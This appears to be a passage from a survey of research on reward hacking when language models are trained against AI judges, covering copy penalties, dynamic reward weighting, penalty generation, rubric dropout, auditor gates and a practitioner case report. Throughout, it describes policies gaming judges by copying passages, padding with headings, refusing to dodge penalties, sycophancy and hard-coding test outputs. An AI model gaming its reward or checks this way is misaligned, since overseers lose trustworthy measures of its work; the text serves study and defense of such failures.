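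Copying is more likely to have increased because it is a safe way to satisfy both parts of the reward than because the penalty saturated. Text copied from a published abstract is already tidy and overlaps perfectly with the passages, so the penalty would lower the reward for the model's own, less tidy answers but not for copied text. Saturation would only remove the penalty's effect once every answer in a group had reached the limit, which would not increase copying.

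To test whether quality suffered, Nagori audited the policies on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with known answers. Nagori counted only answers that a policy stated itself, not copied passages from which a reader could work out the answer. Policies trained with the pipeline's own trainer averaged 0.21 accuracy, compared with 0.51 for the base models. Across twelve retrained policies, accuracy and copying had a correlation of −0.74, so copying statistically accounts for about 55% of the variation in accuracy.

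The audit is an independent measure that reveals damage a reference-free judge would miss, since copied text looks highly faithful to its source. However, the average of 0.21 describes policies from the training pipeline generally, not just those trained with the format penalty. The controlled experiment links the penalty to copying, and the audit links copying to lower accuracy, so the case against the penalty depends on both.

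Missing scores can also cause a judge's average to hide the problem. RAGAS Faithfulness, a widely used automatic score for RAG answers, returned no score for 28% to 41% of answers from policies that copied heavily, compared with 4% to 7% of the base models' answers to the same questions. The two averages therefore cover different portions of the two sets of answers.

Copying did less harm when the policy gave its answer first and then added the copied text, because the reply was cluttered but still contained the answer. Another habit, repeating the question inside a tag, did not reduce accuracy. A format check that treated all three kinds of clutter alike would not account for their different effects on the answer. Copying occurred in three model families, on a general-domain benchmark, and on papers published after the models' training data ended, so memorization of those papers cannot explain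 it.

### Why copying pays

In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested a direct penalty on copying, with an AI checker in the reward. The checker estimates the probability that the retrieved passages support a given sentence. The reward for an answer is the share of its sentences whose probability reaches a threshold.

Let ρ be the share of sentences that the model copied, s_c the share of copied sentences that the checker accepts, and s_a the share it accepts among sentences the model wrote itself. The accepted sentences come from both groups, so the average reward is

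R = ρ × s_c + (1 − ρ) × s_a = s_a + ρ × (s_c − s_a).

If the checker accepts copied sentences more often than original ones, s_c − s_a is positive, and the reward rises as the model copies more, even if the model's own sentences become no more reliable.

Copied sentences really are better supported, so the gap is not just an error by the checker. In an existing set of RAG answers, human annotators found 12.2% of original sentences unsupported, compared with 1.9% of copied ones. With those figures, the formula gives R = 0.878 + 0.103ρ, so an answer would average about 0.92 if 40% of its sentences were copied and 0.98 if all of them were. The reward is supposed to teach the model to write supported sentences, but copying is an easier way to earn it.

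### What a copy penalty did

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to raise this reward, first with plain GRPO and then with either a KL penalty or a copy penalty. They tested the trained models on ASQA, a set of questions that need long answers. The exact-match score measures whether an answer contains the known facts, so it does not depend on the checker. A vacuous sentence is one that the checker would accept from the question alone, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. All columns except length are percentages.

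| Training | Copied text | Refusals | Vacuous sentences | Words per answer | Exact match | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.8 | 6.1 | 21.5 | 73.5 | 45.5 | 87.1 |
| GRPO | 72.8 | 0.0 | 18.1 | 13.7 | 27.6 | 98.9 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 39.2 | 14.7 | 28.5 | 60.0 | 41.8 | 92.3 |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 11.8 | 64.5 | 67.4 | 36.9 | 20.2 | 92.0 |

Plain GRPO nearly reached the maximum reward by copying more and writing very little. The copy penalty reduced copied text from 38.8% to 11.8%, but refusals rose from 6.1% to 64.5%, most of the remaining sentences had almost no content, and exact match fell by more than half. A developer who tracked only the copying rate and the reward would have seen both improve.

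The KL penalty prevented the increase in copying, but it more than doubled refusals and made answers emptier, which is a milder version of the same result. Across the models and datasets, the two penalties led to more copying, less writing or emptier writing in about nine out of ten cases.

Pham and colleagues also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers instead of rewarding new ones. When the preferred answer was the one with more supported sentences, copied text rose to 53.4%. It still rose to 44.9% when the two answers in each pair contained nearly equal amounts of copying.

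### Credit for each sentence

The researchers' remedy, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), gives each sentence its own reward. They chose this partly because GRPO assigns one advantage to the whole answer, so a copied sentence benefits from the good sentences around it. Among sentences whose probability GRPO would change in samples from the untrained models, it would reinforce 75.5% of useful, supported sentences, but also 72.0% of copied sentences and 58.8% of vacuous ones. Because the rates for useful and copied sentences are so close, training can hardly teach the policy to prefer its own writing.

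Under ASC, a sentence earns nothing if it is copied, if the checker would accept it from the question alone, or if the passages do not support it. The copy test is ordinary code that looks for word sequences shared with the passages. The other two tests use the AI checker. A sentence that passes all three receives graded credit based on p, the checker's probability that the passages support it, and κ, the threshold for support:

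credit = max(0, 1 − ln p / ln κ)

With a threshold of 0.5, for instance, the reward is 0 for a probability of 0.5, 0.58 for 0.75, 0.85 for 0.9 and 1 for 1. The policy therefore gets more reward for sentences that are clearly supported than for ones that barely pass.

ASC then compares each sentence with all the sentences in the group of answers:

sentence advantage = (sentence credit − average credit) / standard deviation of the credits

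(The actual formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) A failed sentence gets the lowest possible credit, 0, so it can't be above average and training never reinforces it. Its advantage is negative if any sentence in the group earns credit and zero if every sentence in the group fails, as with a gate that no answer passes.

Pham and colleagues illustrate the difference with a three-sentence answer containing one copied sentence, one vacuous sentence and one useful sentence. The checker accepts all three, so the ordinary reward is perfect and GRPO gives each sentence an advantage of +0.5. ASC gives the useful sentence +1.0 and the other two −1.0.

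Scoring sentences separately also changes the incentive to write less. If an answer has eight supported sentences and two unsupported ones, the ordinary reward is 0.8. Deleting one unsupported sentence raises it to 0.89, which increases the advantage of all the remaining text. Under ASC, the remaining sentences keep the same credits. Refusing to answer does not help either, unless the refusal passes all three tests.

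The researchers tested ASC with four models on five datasets, three of which they had kept out of training. At the median, it reduced the error rate of the models' own sentences by 38% and increased the number of supported original sentences by 46%. In all 20 combinations of model and dataset, any increase in copying, emptiness or refusals, and any shortening of answers, stayed within the margins the researchers had set. Every alternative method raised the ordinary reward, but nearly always through at least one of those shortcuts.

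The evaluation was stronger than in most of the other experiments. Gemma-4-31B, a model from a different family than the training checker, judged the errors, and human annotators confirmed the decrease. The count of supported sentences is somewhat less independent, because it comes from another model in the same MiniCheck series as the training checker. Although ASC made individual sentences more reliable, two AI judges rated its whole answers about equal to those of the untrained models. The judges did not prefer any other method's answers to the untrained models' answers either.

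ASC is itself a set of fixed gates, but it blocks both copying and empty sentences. The copy penalty blocked only copying, which left empty sentences as an easy source of reward. ASC's copy test counts only verbatim sequences above a minimum length, so a policy could still pass by rewording a source sentence just enough. ASC also needs passages to check against, which a request for general advice or a short story may not provide.

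### How the failures differ

Some outputs that game the judge are well formed and pass the format check, as did the comments impersonating the judge in Kenton and colleagues' baseline. A larger penalty cannot help in these cases. The options are a better judge, a second party that points out errors, or a check of the content itself, such as a program that compares the final number with a known solution.

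In other cases, a penalty reduces the behavior it targets, but the policy starts gaming something else. The copy penalty is the clearest example, and Lyu and colleagues saw a similar change when they blocked one string and the policy adopted another. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes a shift of this kind caused by a bonus. A verifier program tested whether each response obeyed the instructions. The researchers were concerned that a policy could satisfy the verifier without properly answering the request, so they added a bonus for responses to which a reference model assigned high probability given the request alone. A response received the bonus only if the verifier also gave it a positive reward.

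The bonus was a fixed weight multiplied by e^L, where L is the average log-probability of the response's tokens (words or parts of words). L rose from −1.50 to −0.68, which corresponds to e^L rising from about 0.22 to 0.51. The policy raised L by repeating itself, since repeated text is easy to predict. The average response grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and the share of two-token sequences that were unique fell from 71% to 18%. Response quality, which was not part of the reward, fell from 3.98 to 1.91. Giving the bonus only to valid responses did not prevent this, because a repetitive response can still obey the instructions.

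Displacement is easy to overlook because the targeted behavior does become less common. To find it, developers need to measure the other ways a model can earn the same reward. For a copy penalty, these include refusals, length and empty statements. For a length limit, developers might check for missing explanations or a sudden change in tone, such as the critics' shift to bold text and emphatic language.

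In a third kind of failure, the format requirement makes the policy worse at the task. Kenton and colleagues tested a variant that required solutions in numbered steps, which might be expected to help a judge find mistakes. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly. The researchers measured accuracy against known answers, so a judge's preference for a different layout cannot explain the result. The numbering may have made the problems harder for the policy to solve or made wrong solutions look more rigorous to the judge. The fall in accuracy alone does not show which.

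Lower accuracy does not always mean that a model has lost a skill. The zeros on GSM8K in Feng and colleagues' experiment came from answers in the wrong format, and Nagori's audit gave no credit when a model copied text instead of stating an answer. In the copy-penalty experiment, if refusals score zero on exact match, the policy's 20.2% came entirely from the 35.5% of questions it did not refuse, so it averaged about 57% on those questions. By the same calculation, the model averaged about 48% before training. The trained policy may have answered only the easier questions, but these figures suggest that its score fell because it refused more questions, not because it had forgotten the answers.

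## Experiments with reward terms that change during training

A fixed penalty cannot adapt when the policy replaces one shortcut with another, as happened under Pham and colleagues' copy penalty, but a reward that changes during training might. Researchers use the word "dynamic" for several different methods. Some adjust the weights on existing reward terms, some add new penalties, some drop rubric criteria at random, and some scale down the reward for answers that look suspicious. Some of the experiments measured only how well training balanced several goals, which does not detect reward hacking, because a policy can balance its goals while gaming all of them.

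### Weights that hold a reward at its useful limit

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) changed the weights on reward terms during training to counter over-optimization, before AI judges became common. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward, METEOR, compared the wording of the model's line with that of the original. The other used a classifier to measure whether the two lines had the same intent, such as asking a question.

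The researchers averaged several other automatic metrics of language quality and diversity to get an independent measure. When they trained on either reward alone, this measure rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. They call the reward's value at the turning point its proxy point. Because the two rewards were correlated, the best combination of values differed from the proxy points found separately.

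With fixed weights, training keeps pushing a reward after it has passed its proxy point. Moskovitz and colleagues made the proxy point a target and let the weight depend on the distance from it. In its simplest form, the update is

new weight = old weight + step size × (target − current average reward)

Suppose a reward term has a target of 0.20 and the step size is 10. If the policy averages 0.18 on that term, the term's weight rises by 0.2, and if it averages 0.22, the weight falls by 0.2. In one version the weight cannot drop below zero, so training stops rewarding a term that has reached its target. The term can still drift past the target as the policy improves on other terms. In another version the weight can turn negative, and training then pushes the term back down. The main objective in both versions is to stay close to the original model.

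This experiment did measure over-optimization, and the constraints improved the evaluation scores. But a developer has to know where quality peaks before setting the target. Moskovitz and colleagues located the peaks either by completing several runs or by repeatedly checking the independent measure during a single run. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applied the method to a reward model based on a language model, and also needed a gold model to find the target.

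A developer can easily choose a target for a format term, such as 98% valid answers. But the judge's score is the term that most needs a limit in RLAIF, and finding its proxy point requires evaluation by people or a stronger judge.

### Weights that balance several goals

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, trained Qwen3-8B to solve mathematics problems correctly, briefly and clearly. A program checked the answers using a yes-or-no rule for each goal. They proposed two ways to change the reward during training.

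The first multiplies every reward in a training step by

0.5 + 1.5 × tanh(ΔHV)

where ΔHV measures how far the latest version of the model extends the best trade-offs found so far. The function tanh rises from 0 toward 1, so the factor is 0.5 when the model has found nothing new and approaches 2 when it has made a large advance. Since all answers in a step share the factor, standard GRPO cancels it when dividing by the standard deviation. Any gain from this method under GRPO, such as the rise in average accuracy from 83.2% to 85.0% in one comparison, therefore probably has another cause, such as chance.

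The second method changes the weights themselves:

new weight = old weight × exp(step size × influence), rescaled so that the weights add up to 1

A goal's influence is the dot product of its gradient with the sum of all the goals' gradients. It is large if progress on that goal also helps the others, or if the goal's own gradient is large. The weight on brevity soon fell from a third to about 0.2, because the policy quickly learned to be brief, and most of the lost weight moved to accuracy. Under GRPO, average accuracy was 83.6%, the same as with the most accurate fixed weights, but answers averaged 650 tokens instead of 831. With two other models, shorter answers were consistently less accurate, and changing the weights during training helped little.

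Lu and colleagues measured the balance between goals and did not test for hacking. Their second rule gives more weight to terms with large gradients, and Ackermann and colleagues found that the gradient norm rises as a policy starts to exploit a judge. The rule might therefore encourage hacking if one of the terms were a judge's score.

Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting (SAW), the method from He and colleagues, needs no gradients. It uses each reward's coefficient of variation, which is its standard deviation across the batch divided by its mean:

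weight of a term = its coefficient of variation / sum of all terms' coefficients

If a share p of answers earns a yes-or-no format reward, the coefficient for that reward is √((1 − p)/p), which is 2 when 20% of answers pass and 0.23 when 95% do. If the coefficient for the other reward stays at 0.5, the weight on format falls from 0.80 to 0.31 as the pass rate rises from 20% to 95%. SAW thus automates a schedule that lowers the weight on format once most answers parse.

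He et al. tested this on tool calling, with one reward for format and another for correctness, both checked by a program. Correctness leveled off first, after 25 to 30 steps, and the policy learned the format later. With SAW, it learned the format sooner. Gains on a separate function-calling benchmark were small. The accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 32.6% to 33.5% under GRPO and from 33.8% to 34.0% under GDPO, which normalizes each reward separately.

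In a second experiment, Gemini 3 Flash rated summaries for quality and conciseness. SAW raised the total score from 18.2 to 18.8 out of 20 under GRPO. The same judge, with the same instructions, supplied both the reward and the final scores, so a policy that had learned to game it would also have scored well. Like Lu and colleagues, He and colleagues measured balance but did not measure hacking.

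SAW's formula can reinforce a judge's errors. A criterion that only 2% of answers satisfy has a coefficient of 7, so it receives a very large weight. This is useful if those answers are the first good ones, but if they use a trick that fools the judge, the formula strongly reinforces the trick while it is still rare.

### Penalties added during training

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) use a method called Dynalize to write new penalties while the policy trains, which changing the weights of existing reward terms cannot do. They tested it on replies from a counselor and on short stories. The main reward came from reward models trained on human preferences, which clinical psychologists provided for the counselor replies. Only the penalties are AI feedback, so the experiment is a hybrid of RLHF and RLAIF.

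Every five steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 of the 512 answers from the previous step, two from each of 16 groups. It also receives the reward model's scores, the penalties already in force, and a record of which answers have a positive advantage. It looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to reward and describes each so that a judge can recognize it in a single answer. A candidate penalty needs evidence from at least two groups, and a second check rejects it if an existing penalty covers the same behavior. Each cycle adds at most one penalty. The system retires a penalty when none of the sampled answers trigger it.

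A smaller judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then checks every new answer against all active penalties in one pass:

reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties that apply

A counseling reply that scores 1.4 but opens with filler and asks three questions at once might trigger two penalties of 0.5 each and end up with 0.4. On the model's scale, a lead of 0.5 corresponds to a 62% probability that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer. According to the penalty-size condition, one such penalty can deter a habit only if the habit adds less than 0.5 to the score, even when the judge never errs.

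Baldo and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B for 200 steps with and without the penalties. The table gives scores on a counseling benchmark (1 to 6) and a writing benchmark (0 to 100). The last two columns are averages for steps 150 to 200.

| Task and reward | Best benchmark score | Late benchmark score | Late reward model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counseling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
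| Counseling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |
| Creative writing, reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 12.19 |
| Creative writing, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 | 10.93 |

The policy trained with penalties scored lower on the reward model and higher on the benchmark, as one would expect if the penalties removed undeserved reward. Its best benchmark scores were also higher, so the penalties did more than slow the decline in quality. Quality still fell slightly after its peak.

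About half of the counseling gain came from one of the benchmark's five criteria, natural and unformulaic language. The late score on that criterion rose from 2.52 to 3.66, while clinical accuracy rose only from 3.54 to 3.73. The method improved style much more than clinical substance, which is unsurprising because the penalties mostly target verbal habits.

GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and graded the benchmark. To check whether this favored Dynalize, two other models, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, graded the same counseling conversations. Their grades showed gaps of 0.46 and 0.64 points late in training, compared with 0.45 for GLM 5.2. Only GLM 5.2 graded the stories. Each task also had only one run with penalties and one without.

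### The habit of opening with "Okay"

When the reward model supplied the whole reward, the share of counseling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. With Dynalize, the share grew in the same way at first. Training started to discourage this opening only around step 47, when a penalty for conversational filler took effect.

Some delay is inevitable because the proposer can describe a habit only after it appears in the sampled answers. If a habit appears in 1% of answers and is equally likely in each, the chance that it appears in at least two of the 16 sampled groups is about 4% per cycle. At 5% of answers, the chance is about 47%. The proposer must then identify the habit as a problem and select it over other candidates. Baldo and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot prevent hacking in advance.

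Opening with "Okay" is harmless in a single reply, but most replies do it, so the problem is also difficult to detect for a judge that reads one reply at a time. A program that counted the first words of the replies in each batch could have detected the trend without an AI judge, but it could not have decided whether the trend was bad.

The stories also became repetitive. By the end of training on the reward model alone, almost all of them contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The repetition even spread to the policy's private reasoning, which the reward model never scored. The share of reasoning that named the online forum the prompts came from grew from 1% to 59%.

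Adding penalties does not end the search for shortcuts. In the counseling run, the system accepted 20 penalties, the last at step 187. Five of them, added at steps 25, 57, 102, 162 and 177, penalize explanations the patient did not ask for. Either the habit kept returning in slightly different forms or the duplicate check missed the overlap. If several of these penalties were active together, a single explanation could have lowered the reward by 0.5 more than once, which would be harmful when a patient needs an explanation.

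Baldo and colleagues also tried to fix the reward model by retraining it on about 30,000 original comparisons plus about 15,000 added pairs of answers to the same prompts. In each added pair, the preferred answer triggered no penalty and the other triggered at least one. The retrained model was about as accurate as before on ordinary test pairs (78.6% against 78.5%). A new policy still hacked it, mostly through habits that had not appeared in the first run, and the same shift to new habits had occurred under fixed penalties. Dynalize could add penalties for the new habits too, and it again scored higher than training on the reward model alone.

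### Rubric criteria dropped at random

Unlike Dynalize, which must detect an exploit before it can respond, the method tested in *Rubric Dropout* requires no detection. It makes each criterion an unreliable source of reward by removing a random share of the rubric's criteria at each training step, always keeping at least three, and calculating the reward from the rest.

Some of the criteria in the training data show why a fixed rubric is easy to game. One medical rubric, for a question about the age at which children get a common elbow injury, requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity", a section titled "Upper Age Limit", and at least two uses of each of two names for the injury. Criteria like these are effectively format checks. Other criteria, such as being well organized, are generic and recur across many prompts, so a template that satisfies them earns reward on all of those prompts.

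The researchers tracked the hacking with two judges. GPT-4o-mini supplied the training reward. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge from another company, graded the policy's answers to separate test prompts with their own rubrics. If a judge were too strict or too lenient by a constant amount, its whole score curve would shift up or down, but this could not make one judge's curve fall while the other's rises.

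In the ordinary medical run, with Qwen3-8B, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising, to 72%. In the science run, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak, to about 46% at step 600. By then the science answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all of them reached the length limit. A length penalty, which ordinary code can compute, might have prevented some of this, but the researchers did not try one.

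The table shows the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model. The late figures are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria dropped | Medical, best | Medical, late | Science, best | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropping about half of the criteria raised scores late in training by 2.0 points on medicine and 7.0 on science. The training judge accepted about the same share of criteria in every run, but the stronger judge confirmed more of those acceptances when criteria were dropped. The largest gains on science were in criteria that require comparisons, limitations or impact, which are harder to satisfy with a template.

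Quality still declined after its peak when dropout was used. On science, it fell by 16.4 points with half of the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Without dropout, stopping the science run at its peak would have given a score of 67.5%, ten points above the late average with dropout. Dropout therefore limits the damage from training too long, but it does not replace an independent measure for deciding when to stop.

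### Why dropping criteria might help, and how sure the gain is

All answers to a prompt face the same subset of criteria, since comparing them would otherwise be unfair. Before GRPO's division by the standard deviation, dropping a share f of the criteria at random multiplies an answer's average advantage by 1 − f. That factor is the same for every answer. The variance it adds is

f(1 − f) × sum of (criterion's contribution to the advantage)²

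Suppose one answer beats its group's average by 3 points on a single criterion, and another beats it by 1 point on each of three criteria. With half of the criteria dropped, the variance of the lead is 0.25 × 9 = 2.25 for the first answer and 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 for the second. The first answer loses its whole lead half of the time, and the second only one time in eight. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore gives the policy a less consistent signal than a broadly better answer does. The researchers offer this as intuition, since their experiments don't establish the mechanism.

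By the same argument, dropping criteria would not help with errors the judge makes throughout the rubric. For example, a claim that the answer meets every requirement can fool a judge on all criteria at once, so it would earn reward whichever criteria remained.

Duplicate criteria also weaken the method. If three criteria express the same requirement, dropping each with a probability of 50% removes all three only 12.5% of the time. The researchers therefore tried grouping criteria with similar wording and dropping each group together. They report scores late in training that were 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than when criteria were dropped separately. A drop rate of 60% was too high. It left the late medical score 0.5 points below the ordinary run's, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered.

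All but one of these comparisons rest on single runs. In the exception, the researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter medical model twice with about half of the criteria dropped. Its late score was 26.2% in one run and 23.1% in the other, compared with 23.2% in the single run without dropout, so the 3-point gain in one run did not appear in the other. The 2.0-point medical gain for the larger model could therefore be chance. The science result is more convincing because it is larger and both dropout rates produced a similar improvement.

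### More weight for discriminating criteria

POW3R, another method for rubric rewards, takes nearly the opposite approach. It gives more weight to criteria that only some answers in a group satisfy, and the most weight to those that about half satisfy. In the version that *Rubric Dropout* uses for comparison, the weight multipliers range from 0.67 to 1.5.

In the medical run with the 8-billion-parameter model, POW3R's late score was 27.0%, compared with 28.2% for the unchanged rubric, and it was lower at every checkpoint in that period. The training judge also wrongly credited a slightly larger share of criteria with POW3R (42.2% against 40.4%). The best scores were nearly equal, so most of the difference arose after the peak. When the policy has just begun to game a criterion, its answers may differ on that criterion, and POW3R would then reinforce the trick. SAW could have the same weakness.

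The evidence against POW3R is limited because the comparison used one run and a simplified version of the method, which did not smooth weights over time or balance criteria within categories. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) reports, by contrast, that POW3R scored 0.9 points above plain GRPO on average rubric scores. The two findings are compatible if POW3R speeds up learning but also speeds up hacking in long runs, though a difference of about one point in either direction could be chance.

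### Rewards scaled by suspicion

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) look for exploits before they train the final policy. In the first stage, they train a model called the Hacker to earn high scores from a fixed reward model. A second model, the Auditor, learns to recognize the Hacker's exploits, and the Hacker earns extra reward for avoiding detection.

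The Auditor estimates the probability that an answer is genuine from the reward model's internal activations, the numbers from which the reward model calculates its score, rather than from the answer itself. Its examples of genuine answers are ones that people preferred, and its examples of exploits are Hacker answers that score higher than the preferred answer but produce a different pattern of activations. The researchers also keep old exploits that the Auditor still misclassifies as genuine, so that its training continues to cover them as the Hacker's tactics change.

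In the second stage, they freeze the Auditor and train a new policy with the reward

reward model's score × (Auditor's probability that the answer is genuine)^γ

The exponent γ sets how severe the gate is. In a test on answers with similarly high scores, the Auditor assigned an average probability of 0.89 to genuine answers and 0.21 to exploits. With γ = 2, a genuine answer at that average would keep 79% of its score, and an exploit would keep 4%.

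The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and code gaming means passing visible tests by tricks such as hard-coding the expected outputs. The last column gives results on tests the policy had not seen.

| Training | Sycophancy | Code gaming | Hidden code tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 3.8% | 31.6% |
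| Reward model only | 67.6% | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Auditor gate | 36.4% | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The researchers did measure hacking, and the hidden tests are good evidence that the gate reduced it without making the code worse. The gate also did better than retraining the reward model on the same exploits. But even with the gate, code gaming was still almost five times as common as before reinforcement learning.

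Too strong a gate can favor bland answers over better ones. Suppose an unusual but excellent answer scores 0.9 and the Auditor gives it a probability of 0.6, while a bland answer scores 0.5 with a probability of 0.95. With γ = 1, the excellent answer earns 0.54 and the bland one 0.48. With γ = 2, they earn 0.32 and 0.45, so training would favor the bland answer. Beigi and colleagues found that the best value was 2 for sycophancy and excessive length, and 3 for code gaming. Above those values, hacking continued to fall, but the gate began to suppress good answers. Even at the best values, the rankings of genuine answers before and after gating had a correlation of only 0.58 to 0.75.

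Multiplication also requires positive scores. If an exploit scored −1, multiplying by a probability of 0.21 would raise its reward to −0.21, so a developer would first have to shift the scores above zero.

This gate changes the reward from answer to answer, but the Auditor stops learning before the policy starts training, so it cannot adapt to an exploit the Hacker never found. An Auditor trained only on sycophancy reduced code gaming from 61.3% to 48.2%, whereas one trained on code gaming reduced it to 19.6%. The method also requires access to the reward model's activations, which developers don't have if they rent an AI judge from another company.

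### Cost, speed and the second judge

The methods differ in what has to happen before the reward changes, and in how much extra work they require.

| Method | What changes the reward | Extra work | Whose errors matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained weights | An average reward passes its target | Independent grading to set the targets | The independent measure's |
| Gradient-based weights | The goals' gradients change | 159% to 189% more time per step with two rewards | Those of the existing scorers |
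| SAW | The spread of a reward changes | Under 3% more time per step | Those of the existing scorers |
| Dynalize | A model notices a habit in several answers | A judge pass on every answer and a larger model every five steps | The proposer's and the penalty judge's |
| Rubric Dropout | A new random subset at every step | No extra judge calls | The training judge's |
| Adversarial Reward Auditing | An answer resembles a known exploit | Training a Hacker and an Auditor first | The Auditor's |

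The timing figures come from He and colleagues, who ran both weighting methods on the same tool-calling task. The methods that take little compute respond immediately, but they rely on statistics that do not distinguish hacking from learning, whereas Dynalize responds to the hacking itself after a delay. An Auditor can act on the first answer that exploits the reward, provided the Hacker found a similar exploit beforehand.

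Rubric Dropout calculates its reward without a second judge, but the researchers needed one to test whether the method worked. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 only for periodic checks because it cost 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini. Dynalize divides the work similarly, using a large model to read a few answers and a smaller one to check them all.

Second judges make mistakes too. Beigi and colleagues report that their Auditor misclassified 4.4% to 6.8% of answers in one direction and 5.2% to 8.6% in the other. Error rates for Dynalize's penalty judge would have to be measured separately for each penalty, because "opens with filler" is much easier to judge than "projects clinical meaning onto the patient's words". The policy also trains against the penalty judge at every step, just as it trains against the reward model, so it can learn wording that keeps the penalized habit but avoids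 the penalty. Critics in Kenton and colleagues' debate experiment similarly learned to exploit their judge's preference for long text.

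## Case reports from practitioners and AI developers

The experiments above were designed to study reward hacking, but developers also encounter it by accident while training models for other purposes, and some publish what they found. These case reports can show that an exploit happens with a real judge and a real policy, and can describe how someone noticed it. They cannot show how often reward hacking happens, because people rarely write up uneventful runs. They also seldom show which change fixed the problem, because a developer usually changes several things at once and moves on.

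EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes many variants of reinforcement learning on coding tasks checked by programs. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompts told them to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the rewards from an exploitable checker and a secure one grew about a fifth as fast as the reward itself.

### A jump from 5% to 95%

The fullest report of a failure with an AI judge is *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026), from a project on teaching models to abstain from unanswerable questions. It describes 16 GRPO runs that combined four base models with four mixtures of rewards. In the run that went wrong, Qwen3-4B trained only on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document. GPT-4o received each reply with the correct answer and graded the reply correct, incorrect or not attempted. Only replies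 graded correct earned a reward.

Judged accuracy changed little for about 400 steps. Within the next few hundred, it jumped from about 30% to 95% on HotpotQA and from about 5% to 95% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that Su had kept out of training. None of the other 15 runs showed such a jump. GPT-4o also graded the SimpleQA replies, so the jump there did not prove that the policy had learned anything.

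Su then searched the replies for the reference answer or its significant words. On a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, GPT-4o judged 31.3% of the replies correct, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer. For the untrained model, the figures were 5.3% and 8.0%. A text search misses correct answers in unusual wording, but that could hardly explain why 85% of the replies GPT-4o accepted lacked the reference answer. Grading the same replies five more times gave 32% to 34%, so the judge was repeating the same mistakes. Su does not explain why the final 31.3% is so far below the 95% peak.

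The replies had also developed a distinctive format. On HotpotQA, 59% contained markdown headings and 55% contained an invented section called "Key context". In the other runs, those shares were at most 22% and 13%.

### The restyling test

To separate style from content, Su had GPT-4o add headings and bullet points to existing replies without changing the underlying answers, then graded the new versions with the same judge. In a second round, GPT-5 did the restyling. The table shows the percentage of Qwen3-4B's replies that GPT-4o judged correct.

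| Training | Questions | Original replies | Restyled by GPT-4o | Restyled by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | SimpleQA | 5.3 | 17.3 | 20.0 |
| None | HotpotQA | 24.0 | 31.3 | 36.0 |
| Mixed rewards | SimpleQA | 4.7 | 16.7 | 22.0 |
| Mixed rewards | HotpotQA | 24.0 | 36.7 | 39.3 |
| HotpotQA only | SimpleQA | 31.3 | 41.3 | 30.0 |
| HotpotQA only | HotpotQA | 50.7 | 46.7 | 45.3 |

GPT-4o's restyling added 7 to 13 points to the scores of models that had not gamed the judge. The policy that had gamed the judge lost points in three of four comparisons, as expected if it had already found a style the judge favored. It gained 10 points in the fourth, which suggests that formatting changes could still raise its score. The test depends on the restyling models following instructions, because a model that corrected an answer would also raise the score. Su reports no separate check for this.

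A parser would not have caught this exploit, because the replies were well formed. A rule against headings would have failed 59% of this policy's HotpotQA replies, but also up to 22% of those from other runs. If the favored style adds about 0.12 to the average reward, as the restyling suggests, the condition worked out earlier requires a penalty above 0.12 / (0.59 − 0.22), or about 0.32. The policy might then have switched to bold text or bullet points.

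### Why the new judge is not a proven cure

Su later replaced the judge's long prompt, which included worked examples and rules for special cases, with five lines asking whether the reply meant the same as the correct answer. Su has since trained many more configurations without seeing the problem again.

This result is encouraging, but the new prompt may not explain it. Su also lowered the judge's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, from 0.5 to 0, and cut its maximum reply from ten tokens to four. The post does not report a rerun of the failed configuration with either judge.

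Hacking was also rare under the old judge. If each new run had the same 1-in-16 chance of hacking, there would still be about a 28% chance of seeing no hacking in 20 runs, and it would take 47 runs to bring that chance below 5%. Repeating the failed configuration several times with each prompt, keeping all other settings fixed, would be a much better test.

### Paying for behavior only when the answer is right

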